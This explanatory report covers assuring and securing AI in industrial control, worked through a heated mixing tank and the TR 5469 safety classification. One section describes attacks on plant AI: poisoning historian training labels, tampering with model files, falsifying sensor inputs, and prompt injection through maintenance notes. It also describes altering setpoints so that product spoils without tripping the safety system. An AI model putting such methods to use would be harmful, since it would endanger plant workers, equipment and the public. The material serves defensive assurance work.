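# AI Techniques in Operational Technology: How Each Fails, How Each Is Attacked, and How to Assure It

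## Operational technology and the kinds of AI used in it

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical processes. It holds boilers at pressure, doses chlorine into drinking water and runs packaging lines. NIST, the US standards institute, counts as OT any programmable system that interacts with the physical environment or manages devices that do, which includes building automation, transport systems and door access control. Computers have run such processes for decades, but software whose behaviour comes from data is newer. The older methods of approving control systems don't suit it well, because they mostly assume that somebody specified the behaviour explicitly.

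### How a control system runs a plant

A hypothetical but ordinary heated mixing tank holds 2,000 litres of a watery liquid and has a stirrer, an inlet valve, an outlet valve, a 50 kW electric heater, a temperature sensor and a level sensor. The tank is controlled by a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that runs a fixed, repeating cycle. In each cycle, the PLC reads both sensors, runs its program, and sets the heater power and the valves. It does this perhaps ten times a second. The product has to stay at 60 °C, so this is the controller's setpoint, the target value it is set to maintain.

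Operators work from a supervisory system, which gathers readings from many controllers, shows them on screens, raises alarms and lets operators enter new setpoints. The two common forms are SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which usually covers scattered sites such as pipelines, and the distributed control system (DCS), which usually covers a single plant. A database called a historian stores the readings, often for years. Engineers installed historians for reporting and troubleshooting, but these databases now also supply much of the data that industrial AI learns from.

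The tank also has safeguards in case its own controls go wrong. An interlock, a fixed rule that blocks an action while a stated condition holds, keeps the heater off whenever the level is below 30%. Ignoring heat losses, the 50 kW heater warms a full tank by about 0.36 °C a minute, so if it sticks fully on, it takes around 70 minutes to heat the liquid from 60 °C to 85 °C. With only 200 litres in the tank, it takes 7 minutes. The interlock usually runs in the same PLC as the rest of the control program, so a fault or an intruder in the PLC can disable it. The tank therefore also has a safety instrumented system, with a separate temperature sensor, logic and switch, that cuts power to the heater at 85 °C whatever the PLC is doing. This system is valuable almost entirely because it is separate, so connecting it to any other system, including an AI system, makes it less valuable.

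### Timing, availability and physical harm

A two-second delay is an annoyance in an office application, but it may mean that a controller has failed, even if its answer is right. Processes vary enormously in how much delay they can tolerate. A minute would make little difference to the full tank, while a turbine's overspeed protection must act within a fraction of a second. A language model that takes several seconds to reply could advise on the tank but is too slow for the turbine's control loop.

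Availability matters more too, because stopping and restarting are expensive and sometimes dangerous. An office IT team can wipe an infected server and restore it from backup. SANS Institute, a security training organisation, points out that a physical process cannot be restored this way; staff have to validate devices, check the process and coordinate with safety engineers before a line restarts. Nearly one in five of the incidents SANS surveyed took more than a month to fix. Help Net Security's *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment* (2026) reports a Palo Alto Networks survey in which operators put the cost of unplanned downtime at a mean of $288,563 an hour, and 42% named old equipment that they cannot patch as their biggest cybersecurity risk. New AI software therefore often has to work beside controllers that nobody will update.

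OT incidents can also harm people and equipment. In SANS's general OT survey for 2026, the share of respondents who said an incident had affected safety rose from 8% to 13%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026). These figures are self-reported and cover cyber incidents of every kind, without separating out any that involved AI.

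Plans for an AI system often rely on operators taking over if it fails. But Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026) reports that only 15% of the 696 practitioners in that SANS survey said their critical processes could sustain safe production for more than 48 hours in manual mode, without the central SCADA or DCS. Another 40% did not know. Losing an AI add-on is much less serious than losing the whole supervisory system, so these figures overstate the problem, but manual operation still counts as a fallback only at plants that have tried it.

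### Functional safety and cybersecurity

Functional safety and cybersecurity are the two professions that manage these risks. Functional safety is the part of physical safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly, and its basic international standard is IEC 61508. Cybersecurity protects information and systems against unauthorised access, alteration and disruption. If the tank's temperature sensor drifts and reads 5 °C low, that is a functional safety problem with no adversary. If someone steals the recipe, that is a security problem that injures nobody. If an attacker raises the safety system's trip point from 85 °C to 120 °C, that is both a security problem and a functional safety problem.

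Accidental failures and attacks call for different evidence. A safety engineer can estimate how often a relay fails and add a second one, but an attacker can deliberately disable both at the same time, so a failure rate gives little assurance against attack. The remedies can also conflict. Locking an account after three wrong passwords is sensible in an office, but it could keep an operator from using a screen needed in an emergency. AI also makes the cause of a problem harder to diagnose. If a model suddenly gives bad temperature estimates, the cause may be a faulty input, a model that no longer matches the process, or an intruder, and all three can look alike from the control room.

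*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the main government guidance, uses "safety" on its own only to mean functional safety. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with the Australian Signals Directorate and other agencies from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is voluntary and creates no legal duties.

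### The Purdue levels

Engineers commonly describe where equipment sits in a plant by its level in the Purdue model, which runs from the physical process at level 0 to the business network at level 5. CISA and its partners took their version of the model from *Controlling network access to ICS systems* (Santander Pelaez, 2023) and added examples of AI for each level. The table lists those examples beside the parts of the tank.

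| Level | Typical equipment | In the tank example | AI uses that CISA and its partners list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, field devices | Sensors, actuators | Temperature and level sensors, heater, valves | A source of training data |
| 1, local controllers | PLCs, remote terminal units | The PLC | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing or keeping to a known safe state |
| 2, local supervisory | SCADA, DCS, operator screens | The operator's screen | Predictive models that pick up early signs of equipment trouble |
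| 3, site-wide supervisory | Historians, manufacturing execution systems | The historian | Predictive maintenance, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5, enterprise | Business networks | Orders, maintenance budgets | Language models and agents for workflow; joint analysis of OT and office data |

Predictive models are mostly used at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. The barrier between these two groups of levels is usually between levels 3 and 4. Plants once tried to have no connection across it. SANS Institute explains that as demand for plant data grew, administrators connected the two sides through firewalls and a demilitarised zone, an intermediate network meant to stop office machines from connecting directly to plant machines. The agencies prefer designs in which the plant pushes data outwards and the AI system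 has no persistent connection back in.

The levels in the table show where software runs, not what it can change, so they do not rank danger. A model in a cloud data centre that is permitted to alter the tank's setpoint acts on level 1, whatever row it appears in, while a model inside the PLC that only lights a warning lamp does not act on the process. The table also describes typical practice at the end of 2025, and vendors have been changing where AI runs. Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment* describes DCS and SCADA products with AI already embedded, and CISA expects devices with built-in AI for engineering and modifying control.

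### The families of AI

The agencies' taxonomy has four main headings: traditional statistical modelling (grouped with rule-based automation), machine learning, large language models and AI agents. It divides machine learning into supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning. The headings overlap because a language model is a machine-learning model and an agent may contain several kinds of model.

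Rules and statistical models are the oldest family. "Heater off if level is below 30%" is a rule, and an engineer can read it and test every branch. For a statistical model, a person chooses the form, for example that a tank loses heat in proportion to how much warmer it is than the room, and estimates a few numbers from data. Such models assume a known kind of distribution and a linear or nearly linear relationship, which lets them provide confidence intervals and coefficients that someone can check against physics. CISA and its partners define AI broadly enough to include ladder logic (the diagram-like language of many PLC programs) and some safety instrumented systems, but they focus their guidance on the learned kinds because those are harder to integrate safely.

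Supervised learning trains a model on examples that come with the right answer. For the tank, an engineer might collect two years of heater current and temperature readings, mark the weeks that preceded a burnt-out heating element, and fit a model to recognise such weeks. If the answers are instead laboratory measurements of the product's concentration, the model is a soft sensor, which estimates a quantity from other measurements. The method depends on having enough correct answers, and a well-run plant has few failures to learn from.

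Unsupervised learning uses data without labelled answers. Its main use in OT is anomaly detection, in which the model learns the ordinary pattern in the data, such as how heater power, level and temperature move together, and gives a high score to whatever departs from it. High heater power with a falling temperature would score high, but so would a harmless new recipe, so a person or a rule still has to decide whether an anomaly matters.

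Reinforcement learning produces a policy, a learned rule that maps an observed state to an action. The designer specifies a reward, and the algorithm tries actions, in a simulator or on real equipment, and adjusts the policy towards those that earn more reward over time. In the tank, the state might be the temperature, level and electricity price, the action the heater power, and the reward at each step $r = -(T-60)^2 - \lambda c$, where $T$ is the temperature in degrees, $c$ is the energy cost and $\lambda$ is a weight the designer picks. If $\lambda$ is too large, the best policy under this reward leaves the tank cold, even though nothing has malfunctioned. Among the families described so far, only reinforcement learning and hand-written rules naturally output a control action, which immediately raises the question of how to limit that action.

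Large language models learn from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, which lets them answer questions, summarise manuals and draft code. An operator could ask one why the stirrer keeps tripping and receive a fluent list of causes. Engineers usually build some randomness into the output, so the same question may get a different answer each time, which is unfamiliar to anyone used to repeatable acceptance tests. The answer may also contain a hallucination, a plausible but false statement. The agencies advise against letting such models make safety decisions.

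An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools. Many current agents are built around a language model, though the definition does not require one. For the stirrer problem, an agent might query the historian, compare the stirrer's current draw with last month's, open a work order and, if it has write access (the ability to change values, commands or logic in the control system), lower the stirrer speed. An agent's risk depends as much on its tools as on its model. With only a read-only connection to the historian, the same model could retrieve and analyse data but could not change the stirrer speed.

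Commercial products combine these techniques freely. A single "AI optimiser" for the tank could contain a soft sensor, a reinforcement-learning policy and a chat window that explains the policy's actions, and each of the three would need its own assurance evidence.

### Training a model and running it

All the learned families have two phases. Write a model as $\hat{y} = f(x;\theta)$, where $x$ is the input (the last hour of tank readings, say), $\hat{y}$ is the output (the temperature ten minutes from now) and $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, of which there may be a dozen or many billions. In supervised learning, training means searching for the $\theta$ that makes the average error over $N$ past examples small:

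$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(f(x_i;\theta)-y_i\right)^2$$

Running the model, or inference, means computing $f$ for a new $x$ with $\theta$ held fixed. Other families optimise a different quantity in training, but the division between training and inference is the same.

Training and inference usually happen in different places and are run by different people. Training can take days on a data scientist's servers, using historian data copied out of the plant. Inference runs repeatedly, either next to the process or over a network link to a cloud service, and must meet the process's deadlines. A language model's supplier has generally trained it long before the plant uses it, and the plant provides only the documents and questions at run time.

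Because $\theta$ is fixed, the model becomes less accurate as the tank changes, for example when scale builds up on the heater, a supplier alters an ingredient, or someone replaces the stirrer. Engineers call this drift. Retraining on fresh data is the obvious fix, but it changes $\theta$, so the system is no longer quite the one that passed its tests. Some products update themselves continuously, so they have no fixed version to approve.

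### Four places where an attacker can interfere

An attacker can attack an AI system in operational technology through its training data, the model, its live inputs, or the route from its output to the equipment. The system also has the ordinary weaknesses of networked software, and CISA stresses that access control, auditing and encryption still apply.

In data poisoning, an attacker alters the training data. Suppose someone with access to the historian's copy on the office network relabels the weeks before each heater failure as normal. The next model trained on those records will classify the warning signs as normal. The tampering may end months before it has any effect, and it needs no access to the control network.

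The model is a file that someone can replace or alter. A cryptographic signature will catch a swap made after the supplier released the file, but not one made at the supplier. IBM's 2025 study of data breaches, as Food Engineering summarises it, found that 13% of responding organisations had suffered breaches involving AI models or applications, and that 97% of those organisations lacked proper access controls for AI. The breaches most commonly came through compromised applications, interfaces or plug-ins in the supply chain. These were business systems, so the figures show that such breaches happen but not how often they happen in plants. An attacker could also steal the model, which can retain, in statistical form, process readings from its training data that would otherwise soon lose their value.

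An intruder can attack a model's live inputs even when the training data and the model are sound. If the intruder makes the temperature signal read 50 °C while the tank is at 60 °C, the model will recommend more heat. A simple controller would do the same, but a learned model has more inputs to falsify and is sometimes sensitive to small, carefully chosen changes that a person would overlook. A language model's input is text, and the corresponding attack is prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in a maintenance note or a supplier's PDF and the model follows them as though the operator had typed them.

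Finally, an attacker can change the AI's output on its way to the equipment, so that the model recommends 62 °C but the PLC receives 92 °C. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption* (2026), which covers a SANS survey on AI in OT, describes the likely results as a setpoint beyond what the equipment can safely handle, or a change faster than the process can absorb, ending in an unplanned shutdown or a safety trip. Controllers do little to prevent this, since level 1 devices often lack authentication, according to the OT Security Notes (2026), a set of university lecture notes. If the tank's setpoint is changed to 92 °C, the safety system cuts the heater at 85 °C and the plant loses a batch. A setpoint of 84 °C is in some ways more effective for the attacker, because it spoils the product just as thoroughly without triggering the trip.

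### How many plants use AI

The most direct figure on adoption comes from the SANS Institute's *AI Threats to OT and ICS Security* (2026), by SANS instructor Michael Hoffman. According to Help Net Security, 37% of the organisations it covers have deployed or are piloting AI for OT automation, production optimisation or process control. The figure does not distinguish a pilot on one pump from a deployment across ten sites.

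Other surveys report very different figures. Cisco surveyed more than 1,000 decision-makers in manufacturing, utilities and transport and found 61% actively deploying AI at scale and only 14% still exploring or piloting it, according to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity is now the price of admission for industrial AI* (2026). Palo Alto Networks found 19% using it in four or more operational areas. These results may be compatible, because Cisco asked about industrial AI in general, including quality inspection, while Palo Alto's threshold of four areas excludes a plant with one very consequential system. Both companies sell products for connecting or securing industrial plants. The SANS survey also had a sponsor, and a marketing director from the security vendor OPSWAT was to present its results alongside Hoffman.

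The larger difficulty is that respondents select themselves. People who choose to answer a questionnaire about AI threats to OT may work disproportionately at organisations that have AI or worry about it. If organisations with AI were twice as likely to respond, a sample figure of 37% would correspond to about 23% of the whole population. If they were half as likely, it would correspond to about 54%. Help Net Security's account does not give the number of respondents, but a larger sample would not correct this bias. Respondents may also not know the answers. For 26% of the operational deployments in the SANS survey, the respondent was unsure whether the system could write to the controls.

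The 37% figure is decent evidence that AI for operating plants has spread well beyond a few showcase sites, but poor evidence that more than a third of plants have it. Comparisons within one survey are more reliable because the same people answered both questions. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026), a vendor-sponsored survey on AI for OT cybersecurity (a narrower subject than process control), found that 87.7% of respondents were using, evaluating, piloting or planning such AI, while 7.9% had deployments covering several functions and 5.0% had agents in production. A gap that wide between interest and use would remain even if the sample were quite biased. Only 11.9% had drawn up and checked a formal list of the AI decisions that could affect the physical process, the safety systems or the plant's ability to keep running.

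## Classifying a proposed system before choosing how to assure it

Before a plant can list the AI decisions that matter to its process, someone has to work out what each proposed system is and what it can affect. Five questions cover most of this. Does the job need AI? Which technique does the product use? Does it have write access? Does it keep learning in service? How would its failure affect a safety function? It helps to ask them in this order, because a "no" to the first makes the rest unnecessary, and nobody can judge the effect of a failure without knowing what the system can reach.

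### Whether a simpler method would do

CISA and its partner agencies advise owners to check whether an established capability meets the need before they pursue a newer, more complex one. The comparison should cover security, performance, complexity, cost, the effect on safety, and whether the organisation has the capacity to maintain an AI system. In the agencies' example, a fictional industrial generator breaks down too often, and the project has to give 30 days' warning of a failure, cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and keep false alarms rare. These are good targets because a plain vibration alarm could be judged against them too. But the agencies wrote the goal as "Implement an AI-powered predictive maintenance solution", which commits the owner to AI before the comparison is made. A better goal would be to get 30 days' warning of a failure, with or without AI.

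The heated mixing tank shows how much a simple calculation can settle. Suppose a supplier offers a reinforcement-learning optimiser that moves the temperature setpoint so that the heater runs when electricity is cheap. A control engineer would start from an energy balance:

$$C\,\frac{dT}{dt} = P - k\,(T - T_{\text{room}})$$

Here $C$ is the heat capacity of the full tank, about 2.3 kWh per °C, $P$ is the heater power and $k$ describes heat loss. Only $k$ is unknown, and it can be found with one cooling test. If the tank takes two hours to cool from 60 °C to 58 °C in a 20 °C room with the heater off, $k$ is about 0.06 kW per °C, and holding 60 °C takes about 2.4 kW. Conventional model-based control can use this equation and tomorrow's electricity prices to plan the heating, and an engineer can check every term.

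The same equation limits what any optimiser could save by shifting heating to cheaper periods. If the product tolerates a 2 °C variation, the tank can store about 4.7 kWh of cheap heat at a time, which is worth 93 cents at a price difference of $0.20 per kWh. Reinforcement learning can't raise this limit, because it comes from the tank. One price cycle a day would save about $340 a year, which wouldn't pay for the assurance work.

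Some tasks, such as judging a product's texture from a camera image, have no equation to start from, so a learned model may be the only candidate. Professional opinion may also shift. Kindermann (2025), who heads functional safety at the industrial sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, writes in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* that an engineer who used AI in a safety function today would have to defend taking that risk. He adds that an engineer may someday have to defend not using AI when it would have prevented an accident.

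### Technique and write access

If AI is still an option after the comparison, the next step is to name the technique used in each part of the product, since many products combine several. The supplier should be able to say what data each part learned from, whether it outputs a number, an alarm, an action or text, and whether the same input always gives the same output.

It can be hard to establish whether a system has write access. Help Net Security reports that in the SANS survey, 26% of operational AI deployments have write access, mostly through the cloud. Respondents were unsure about another 26%, so the true share could be anywhere from 26% to 52%, assuming the other answers were correct.

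A typical deployment combines AI, cloud hosting and control equipment from three different companies. According to the SANS report, none of them documents whether the combination can send commands. At the tank, for example, the AI supplier might document a product that publishes a recommended setpoint, the cloud host a gateway that carries messages in both directions, and the automation vendor a PLC that accepts new setpoints from any authenticated gateway. Each company describes its own product accurately, but none documents the write path that the three products form together.

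The plant therefore has to trace the path itself. CISA recommends contracts that require vendors to give explicit details of AI features and let the operator control whether those features are on. It also recommends asking whether a product can run on the premises without a continuous connection to the vendor's cloud. CISA also suggests a software bill of materials (a list of the components inside a product), but this would help less here because it doesn't show what the plant's configuration permits. An engineer can get more convincing evidence by logging in with the AI system's own account, connecting to a spare PLC configured like the real one, and trying to change the setpoint. If the setpoint changes, the system has write access, even if the supplier didn't intend it to.

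### Learning in service and the effect of a failure

A model learns in service if its parameters change after the plant has accepted it. A soft sensor that adjusts itself to each day's readings learns in service, but one that engineers retrain offline every quarter and then approve again does not. A language model in a supplier's cloud is harder to classify because it may learn nothing from the plant, yet the supplier can replace it overnight with a version the plant has never tested. Unless the contract fixes the version, it seems prudent to treat it as learning in service.

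The last question concerns safety functions. A safety function brings the equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a specific hazardous event threatens. The tank's is the trip that cuts heater power at 85 °C. An AI system could damage this protection by stopping the trip from working, which is the case people usually look for. It could also leave the trip intact and call on it more often. If something demands the trip $D$ times a year and the trip fails on a fraction $p$ of demands, the tank overheats at a rate of roughly

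$$f = D \times p$$

If there is one demand on the trip every ten years and the trip fails once per hundred demands, the tank overheats about once in 1,000 years. An optimiser that drives the tank to 85 °C once a year raises the frequency to once in 100 years without changing the trip.

### Usage levels and technology classes

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually called TR 5469, turns these answers into a grade. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces the text unchanged. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it sets no requirements, and it offers its classification only as an example. The classification has two axes. The usage level is how closely the AI bears on a safety function, and the technology class is how far known methods can show that the AI has the required safety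 properties.

The tank examples in this table are illustrations and do not come from TR 5469.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Illustration at the tank |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, where automated decisions by the AI are possible | A model decides when to cut heater power |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, without automated decisions, for example in diagnostics | A model checks the trip's temperature sensor for faults |
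| B1 | Used only during development, where the resulting function can make automated decisions | A tool writes the trip logic |
| B2 | Used only during development, where the resulting function cannot make automated decisions | A tool writes the safety system's status display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | An optimiser changes how often the trip has to act |
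| D | Outside the safety function and without effect on it, thanks to sufficient segregation and behaviour control | A model forecasts energy bills from exported data |

Applying the boundaries takes judgement. The evaluation of an A2 diagnostic can change if the safety system relies on it heavily. Level C also includes AI that clearly adds risk reduction beyond what the plant needs, provided its failure isn't critical to the acceptable level of risk. The wording for B1 and B2 is terse, and the table follows its most natural reading.

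AI belongs to Class I if engineers can develop and review it under existing functional safety standards. A simple linear function qualifies when an engineer sets its parameters by hand, because a reviewer can assess the knowledge behind them in the usual way. Learned parameters can also qualify if engineers can analyse and verify them afterwards. A regression with four coefficients that agree with the physics might reach Class I, but a neural network doing the same job would not. This is another reason to try the simpler method first.

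In Class II, existing standards cover only part of what is necessary, but developers can identify extra requirements and methods for the rest. In Class III, existing standards are insufficient and no known methods fill the gap. The class therefore depends partly on the state of engineering knowledge, and an unchanged system could move from Class III to Class II if new methods are developed.

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III | Learning |
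|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B1, B2, C | Existing risk reduction concepts apply | An appropriate set of requirements for each level | No suitable properties and methods known at publication | Offline only, during development |
| D | Existing risk reduction concepts apply | Existing risk reduction concepts apply | Existing risk reduction concepts apply | Possible in service |

TR 5469 prints the first row as five rows with the same entries, so the Class II column is less helpful than it looks. An A1 trip and a level C optimiser both need "an appropriate set of requirements", but the table doesn't list those requirements. The developer has to assemble them from existing risk reduction concepts and a long review of techniques.

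One component can also contain elements of different classes. The software libraries that do a neural network's arithmetic are ordinary code, which engineers can review to Class I, while the trained model that uses them is more likely to be Class II or III. Classifying them separately helps with planning, because the libraries, compilers and hardware need no new kind of evidence. Well-tested libraries don't justify a supplier's claim of Class I for the whole product, because a model with badly chosen parameters gives wrong answers even when the arithmetic is correct.

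### Why Class III is confined to level D

At levels A1 to C, the safety argument needs some claim about how the AI behaves. At A1 the claim might be that the model always cuts the heater in time, while at C it might only be that the optimiser won't cause a demand on the trip more than once in ten years. By definition, no known methods adequately support such claims for a Class III system, so it has no accepted route to approval at these levels.

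This treats a Class III optimiser as strictly as a Class III trip, although the trip matters much more. The defence is that without a method the plant cannot show that the optimiser's influence is small. The entry describes knowledge at the start of 2024, so a supplier may argue that later methods have moved its product into Class II. The supplier should then have to produce those methods, not just a good test score.

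The bar on learning in service has a similar basis, because a model that keeps changing is no longer the one that passed its tests. This is not a problem at level D, where the safety argument does not depend on the model's behaviour. TR 5469 is not quite consistent about the other levels. The notes to its table permit only offline learning at levels A1 to C, while a later passage merely advises very careful consideration before using self-changing systems at those levels. The table is the better guide for an approver because it is stricter.

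A Class III proposal can still go ahead if its developers change the class or the level. To change the class, they can extract what the model has learned and rebuild it as conventional software. If an optimiser always preheats the tank by 1 °C before the evening price rise, an engineer can write that as a rule, test it and discard the model.

They can change the level by redesigning the plant around the AI until nothing the AI does affects a safety function. Level D requires both segregation and behaviour control. TR 5469 gives the example of a sandbox or hypervisor, software that isolates programs sharing one computer, which prevents a faulty model from corrupting the safety program's memory. This would not be enough at the tank, because the optimiser and the trip act on the same 2,000 litres of liquid. Even if they share no computer, the optimiser can heat that liquid until the trip has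 to act. The plant must also use the kind of supervision function that TR 5469 describes to keep the optimiser's commands within limits that prevent this. The safety argument then depends partly on those limits, so they need assurance of their own.

Redesign does not always bring a system to level D. Engineers often cannot build a reliable set of correct answers to test against when the system uses reinforcement learning. Where they cannot build one, for this or any other system, TR 5469 suggests separating the risks from the AI's influence, and it classifies the result as level C. A Class III model would still have no accepted route at that level.

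Level D also means less than "safe", since a level D model can still ruin every batch. And TR 5469 does not cover how to control malicious action, so segregation that holds against accidents may fail against an intruder who can edit the firewall rules.

### The successor, TS 22440

ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, is due to succeed the 2024 report. It is a technical specification, so unlike a technical report it can set requirements that a buyer can write into a contract. It began as one document, but on 6 May 2024 ISO/IEC closed that project and registered Part 1 of a three-part series.

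Part 1 will contain the requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards institute's entry for it, describes a document for use with existing functional safety standards, so Part 1 will not replace IEC 61508. Part 2 will give guidance. The proposal for it, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, includes general considerations on how security threats can affect safety. The proposal also describes a joint working group of the AI and functional safety committees, whose members have traditionally approached software quite differently.

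Part 3 will contain worked examples, which the 2024 scheme badly needs. ISO/IEC took comments on a committee draft of Part 3 until 11 April 2026, and there has been no public sign since then that any part has been published. BSI, the British standards body, still lists TR 5469 as current.

Just before the group met in Sydney in October 2025, Kindermann, who is involved in the work, said he expected it to press AI developers for requirements management, configuration management and solid proof that the concept is valid. He noted that some people want only light rules for risk reduction below SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level. A buyer can ask a supplier for all three kinds of evidence without waiting for the final text.

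### Five proposals for the mixing tank

The grades for the following systems are inferences from the definitions in TR 5469, which does not classify any of these systems. Assessors at a different plant could reasonably assign different grades.

| Proposal | Write access | Learns in service | Usage level (inferred) | Technology class (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality soft sensor | No | No | D | I for a short checked formula, II for a neural network |
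| Anomaly detector | No | Often | C | II at best |
| Reinforcement-learning setpoint optimiser | Yes | Possibly | C, or D after redesign | III |
| Language-model assistant | No | Supplier may replace the model | C, or D with strict procedures | III |
| Language model that drafts PLC code | No, unless it can load code | Supplier may replace the model | B1 for trip logic, C for ordinary control code | III for the model, possibly I for the reviewed code |

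The soft sensor estimates the product's concentration and shows it to the operator. If the estimate is wrong, the plant sells a bad batch or scraps a good one, but the 85 °C trip works as before. The sensor's grade depends on the chemistry. If a high concentration could make the liquid react and heat itself, an operator who trusts a false low reading might let the tank heat up towards the trip temperature, and the sensor would belong at level C. If somebody later connected the estimate to the trip, the sensor would be at A1. An approval should therefore name both the model and the permitted uses of its estimate.

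The anomaly detector probably belongs at level C, because an operator who responds early to an alert may prevent a demand on the trip. This help is harmless so long as nobody relies on it. If the maintenance manager inspects the heater half as often because the detector is in place, a missed fault becomes more serious and the plant should repeat the assessment. Many detectors also update their model of normal operation continuously, which the table does not allow at level C. The plant could either freeze the model between approvals or claim level D, which would require showing that the alerts have no effect on the safety function.

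The setpoint optimiser is the clearest case for redesign. Its savings are poor, as the energy balance showed, but the same reasoning applies to larger vessels, where the savings are better. To reach level D, the plant would need the PLC to reject any setpoint outside 55 to 65 °C, and would also need a limit on how often the setpoint can change. Without the second limit, a policy could move the setpoint up and down every few seconds within the allowed range, making the heater's relay switch constantly. This wears the relay, and a worn relay can weld shut and leave the heater fully on, which is the fault the trip exists to catch. The plant should also check whether the policy explores, meaning that it tries random actions to learn from them. TR 5469 warns specifically against random exploration by a system that controls process parameters and has no proper disconnection from the dangerous process.

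The language-model assistant answers questions from manuals and can't write to anything, but an operator who follows its advice could still disable a safety function. For example, it might wrongly tell a night-shift operator that it is fine to bypass the trip during cleaning. TR 5469 cautions that human oversight sometimes fails to reduce such risks sufficiently and can add new ones. Level D is defensible only if the plant's procedures prevent the advice from affecting safety functions, such as by requiring a physical key for the bypass and a permit that a second person checks against the approved manual.

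The code-drafting model is the hardest to place, because it produces ordinary PLC code. If it drafts the trip logic, it is at B1, and as a Class III tool it has no accepted route. An engineer might object that the plant runs the code, not the model, and that a reviewer can read every line. TR 5469 gives this some support, since it allows knowledge extracted from a model to be implemented as traditional software. Much depends on how independent the review is. The code could plausibly count as Class I if engineers write the specification themselves, test the code against it and would reject the same faults from a human programmer, because the assurance then rests on their work rather than on the model. Skimming a draft that looks right leaves the assurance resting on the model. The ordinary heating program also needs care, even though it is outside the safety system, because a mistake there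 can raise the demand on the trip, as a bad optimiser can.

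## Supervised learning for predicting faults and estimating measurements

Plants commonly use supervised models to predict faults, estimate measurements as soft sensors, and identify defective products in camera images.

*Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (Chigullapally, Vittala and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network fitted to three years of readings from an industrial press, including motor current, hydraulic pressure and temperature. It predicted breakdowns up to a month ahead. In another case, a network checks images of disposable gas lighters on a production line for cracks and misaligned parts. An inspection model must be fast as well as accurate, because if it takes longer to process an image than the line takes to deliver the next product, some products go unchecked.

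Training minimises the average error over labelled examples, and most of the trouble comes from the averaging and from the choice of examples.

### What a low average error hides

Faults are rare, so they contribute little to an average. Suppose a fraction $p$ of cases are real failures, and the model raises a false alarm on a fraction $F$ of the healthy cases and misses a fraction $M$ of the failures. Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, write its accuracy, the share of cases it gets right, in a form equivalent to

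$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - (1-p)F - pM$$

Accuracy can hide missed failures when failures are rare. *A Benchmark of Causal vs. Correlation AI for Predictive Maintenance* (2025) uses data from computer-controlled cutting machines in which 3.3% of cases are failures, so a model that always predicts "no failure" is 96.7% accurate. The benchmark assumes that a missed failure costs $25,000 and a false alarm $500. Over 1,000 cases, the model that always predicts "no failure" would miss 33 failures and cost $825,000. A model that missed three failures and raised 100 false alarms would cost $125,000, although it would be only 89.7% accurate.

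Real industrial results show the same gap. *Enhancing failure prediction in nuclear industry* (2025) reports a model that predicts faults in sampling equipment with 99.32% accuracy, but its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of faults caught, is 56.36%. It also gives only three hours' warning, which is short for planning maintenance. This was still an improvement on the existing rule-based monitoring, which gave no warning. A version that combined the rules' knowledge with the data did better still.

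Developers can make missed failures count for more during training. This is often sensible, but the model then tends to overstate the probability of failure until someone corrects its output. Retraining on data from ordinary operation can also worsen the imbalance between normal and failure examples. TR 5469, in the text adopted by the Bureau of Indian Standards, warns that reinforcing a model with common observations can steer it away from behaviour that is rarer but just as real.

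### A soft sensor outside its range

Suppose an unwanted by-product forms in the tank, and its concentration in milligrams per litre depends on the temperature $x$ as $y = x^2/100$. The plant doesn't know this formula. It has laboratory results of 16 at 40 °C and 49 at 70 °C, so an engineer draws a straight line through them and uses it as a soft sensor:

$$\hat{y} = 1.1x - 28, \qquad \hat{y} - y = \frac{(x-40)(70-x)}{100}$$

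| Temperature (°C) | True value | Soft sensor | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| 55 | 30.25 | 32.5 | +2.25 |
| 60 | 36 | 38 | +2 |
| 70 | 49 | 49 | 0 |
| 85 | 72.25 | 65.5 | −6.75 |
| 90 | 81 | 71 | −10 |

Between 40 and 70 °C, the error never exceeds 2.25 mg per litre. Above 70 °C, it keeps growing, and the soft sensor reads low when there is the most by-product. If the limit is 75 mg per litre, the tank passes it at 86.6 °C, but the soft sensor doesn't read 75 until 93.6 °C.

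An ordinary test would not reveal the problem. For readings spread evenly from 40 to 70 °C, the root-mean-square error (an average that gives large errors extra weight) is 1.64. If one reading in a thousand comes from 90 °C instead, the error rises only to 1.67.

The plant will probably have no readings from 90 °C, because the safety system turns off the heater at 85 °C. The tank would normally reach that temperature only if something had gone badly wrong. Records from real plants can be just as lopsided. In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026), 96.4% of the labelled segments from the plant show steady operation, and none show startup, shutdown or trouble.

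A neural network could follow the curve more closely between 40 and 70 °C, but its behaviour at 90 °C would depend on its design, since it has no data there. A laboratory test at 80 °C would help, as would advice from a chemist who knows that the relation is quadratic, but more readings between 40 and 70 °C wouldn't help much.

### Drift, scarce failures and misleading labels

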